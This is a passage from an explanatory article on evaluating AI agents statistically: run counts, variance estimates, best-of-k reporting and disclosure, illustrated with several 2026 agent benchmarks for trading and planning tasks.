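To estimate a mean to within d dollars with 95% confidence, testers need about (1.96 × s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation across runs. In the three-task example, one pass has a standard deviation of $81, so estimating the mean to within $20 would take about 63 passes.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two agents whose scores have the same standard deviation, s, each agent needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs. Detecting a $50 difference would therefore take about 42 runs per agent. Because s is squared, a small change in it can greatly change the number of runs needed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point improvement on their coding benchmark takes 8 runs per agent at the lowest standard deviation they observed (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8 points).

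These formulas require an estimate of s, and a few trial runs give a poor one. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × the estimate | 6.3 × the estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × the estimate | 2.9 × the estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × the estimate | 1.8 × the estimate |
| 20 | 0.76 × the estimate | 1.5 × the estimate |

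If three runs give a standard deviation of $100, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from $52 to $630. The upper value would require almost 150 times as many runs as the lower one.

Testers can get a better estimate by combining tasks whose scores vary by similar amounts between runs. Averaging the variances from 20 such tasks with three runs each narrows the interval to between 0.8 and 1.3 times the estimate. For a task with only one valid run, *RecurSciBench* similarly uses the average variance of the agent's other tasks in the same field.

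Rare disasters require a separate calculation. If an agent makes n runs without a ruinous loss, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of ruin is about 3/n. The exact limit is 26% after ten such runs, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

### What to disclose

Readers need the following details to interpret a best-of-k figure:

- The value of k, and the total number of runs of every prompt, model and setting that the testers tried, including trial runs.
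- Whether the maximum is for each task or for a whole pass through the benchmark.
- What selected the best run, and whether it did so before or after the user would have had to commit money.
- How many runs failed or were left out, why, and what score they received.
- The cost of every run, including failed runs, and the cost of selecting the best one.
- The result of every run, with the task, date, model version and random seed.
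- The result of a simple baseline, such as doing nothing, or buying and holding the same assets.

Leaving out failed runs can make an agent look much better than it is. In the forecasting tests by Bencsik and colleagues, 15 of Haiku 4.5's 50 runs produced unusable files because they mislabeled the predictions. Haiku's published median covers only the 35 valid runs, so readers also need to know that 30% of its runs failed. *RecurSciBench* leaves out any task without a valid run, which could similarly favor an agent that fails completely on the hardest tasks.

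Costs can also vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation among successful runs only, to separate it from the effects of failure. A user pays for failed runs too, so a report on profit should include their cost.

A baseline can show that the agent contributed very little. Before Zhang, Motaali and colleagues revised their benchmark, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness had been doing most of the task, and the grader checked the format of the records but not whether they were correct.

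### Current practice in three benchmarks

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 combinations of model and harness on four kinds of financial work, with three runs of each. It reports means and standard deviations across runs, and compares the trading results with buying and holding each stock. If an agent fails to submit a trading decision, the paper counts it as a decision to hold instead of dropping that day.

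Readers can work out roughly how good the best of three runs was from the mean and standard deviation. The highest of any three results is between 0.58 and 1.15 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is the same range below it. When GPT-5.4 traded Microsoft shares through the Claude Code harness in early 2026, its three runs gained 17.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 27.8 percentage points. Its best run must have gained between 33% and 50%, and its worst must have been between a 15% loss and a 1% gain. Buying and holding the shares lost 23.4%.

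Ranking by the best run would probably have changed the winner in *Herculean*'s trading test. GPT-5.4 with the OpenClaw harness had the highest average Sharpe ratio, 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its best run scored about 0.8. With Claude Code, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.4, but the standard deviation was 0.9, so its best run scored at least 0.9.

Peng and colleagues also ran a second test on market data from after the models' release. For each type of market work, they took the three combinations with the highest average Sharpe ratios in the first test and ran each one three more times. Because they chose the combinations before the new runs, the new results don't include the luck that helped those combinations get chosen. The trading results leave out transaction costs, and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

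In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) had five models each manage a simulated portfolio in two harnesses over 26 two-week rounds. They ran nine of the ten model-harness combinations five times each and compared them with eight passive strategies. In one harness, DeepSeek V3.1 returned 28.6% on average, slightly more than the 27% return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

The highest Sharpe ratio, 9.82, came from a Qwen3 agent that also beat all eight passive strategies but completed only five of the 26 rounds. Qu and Chen ran this agent seven times, and it never completed all 26. They publish the completion rate beside the returns and recommend that every trading benchmark do the same.

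They also ran one agent repeatedly and found that its Sharpe ratio varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.42. They then removed parts of the harness, such as its memory or news feed, but no removal changed the Sharpe ratio by clearly more than this. The largest average change was an increase of 0.66.

A threshold of 0.42 is a simple precaution, but it doesn't account for the number of runs behind each average. If each average came from three runs, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.34. An increase of 0.66 would then fall just short of the usual cutoff for statistical significance, even before correcting for testing several changes.

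*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 107 planning problems, such as routing deliveries and scheduling staff. A solution passed if it obeyed all the rules and scored above 0.4 for quality. The paper also reports pass rates at stricter thresholds, where some agents with similar pass rates at 0.4 differ widely.

They ran only one combination, DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code, more than once. The table gives its results from three runs.

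| Difficulty | Average pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

Across all difficulty levels, DeepSeek solved 47 problems at least once but only 14 every time. The other 33 had mixed results, which implies that its total for a single run has a standard deviation of about 3.3 problems. GPT-5.4 leads the benchmark with 38 problems solved, and Claude Opus 4.6 is second with 37. If both vary as much as DeepSeek, the difference between their single runs has a standard deviation of 4.7 problems, so a one-problem lead is too small to show which model is better.

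Even DeepSeek's results may understate the variation. Two of its three runs came from the same batch, and for the third, Li and colleagues used the run "closest to the main-table profile". Choosing a run because it resembles an earlier result can make an agent look more consistent than it is.

### The cost of repeated runs

Repeated runs of long tasks can be expensive, and Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for academic groups. They argue that bad decisions based on noisy results cost more. This is plausible for a company choosing an agent to manage money, but it doesn't help a small team that can't afford the runs.

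The objection hardly applies to best-of-k reports, because the testers have already made k runs. Other testers may find the cost lower than they expect. *Herculean* cost about $5,500 for all 30 combinations, or roughly $15 for each run of one type of work.

A small team could test fewer agents and run each one several times. The 16 complete runs in *ORAgentBench* would have covered four agents with four runs each. The leaderboard would be shorter, but readers would have some idea of which differences were real.

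Testers can sometimes use fewer tasks, too. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed completed benchmarks to find when partial results supported the same conclusions about pairs of agents as the full results. A small share of the tasks was enough for AppWorld and τ-bench. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified required nearly all of its tasks, and even 95% of the tasks in the smaller SWE-bench Lite were too few.

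Cutting tasks from a benchmark is riskier when testers score agents by total dollars. In SCONE-bench, leaving out one contract would have removed about 95% of Opus 4.5's total. Testers who want a smaller benchmark should keep the few tasks with the most money, or score each task relative to a reference profit.

Another option is to run the most variable tasks more often. For a given total number of runs, the estimate of a total is most precise when each task's number of runs is proportional to its standard deviation. In the three-task example, changing from five runs each to nine for task A, two for B and four for C would lower the expected standard error from $36 to $30. Reaching $30 with equal numbers of runs per task would take about 22 runs in total instead of 15. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, extra runs would be most useful on the 35 tasks with mixed results.

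A task that looks consistent after two or three runs may still have rare, large losses, so every task should get a minimum number of runs. Testers should decide how to assign the extra runs before starting them, because stopping whenever the results look good inflates the score. Because the tasks will have different numbers of runs, testers must estimate best@k at the same k for every task.

The easiest improvement is to publish the result of every run. For an agent that attempts 20 tasks eight times each, the table has 160 numbers. Readers can use it to calculate the mean, the share of losses and best@k for any k up to eight, and other researchers can add their own runs without repeating the first eight. Full logs take up more space, but they let readers check how failed runs went wrong and whether the agent tried many strategies within a single run.
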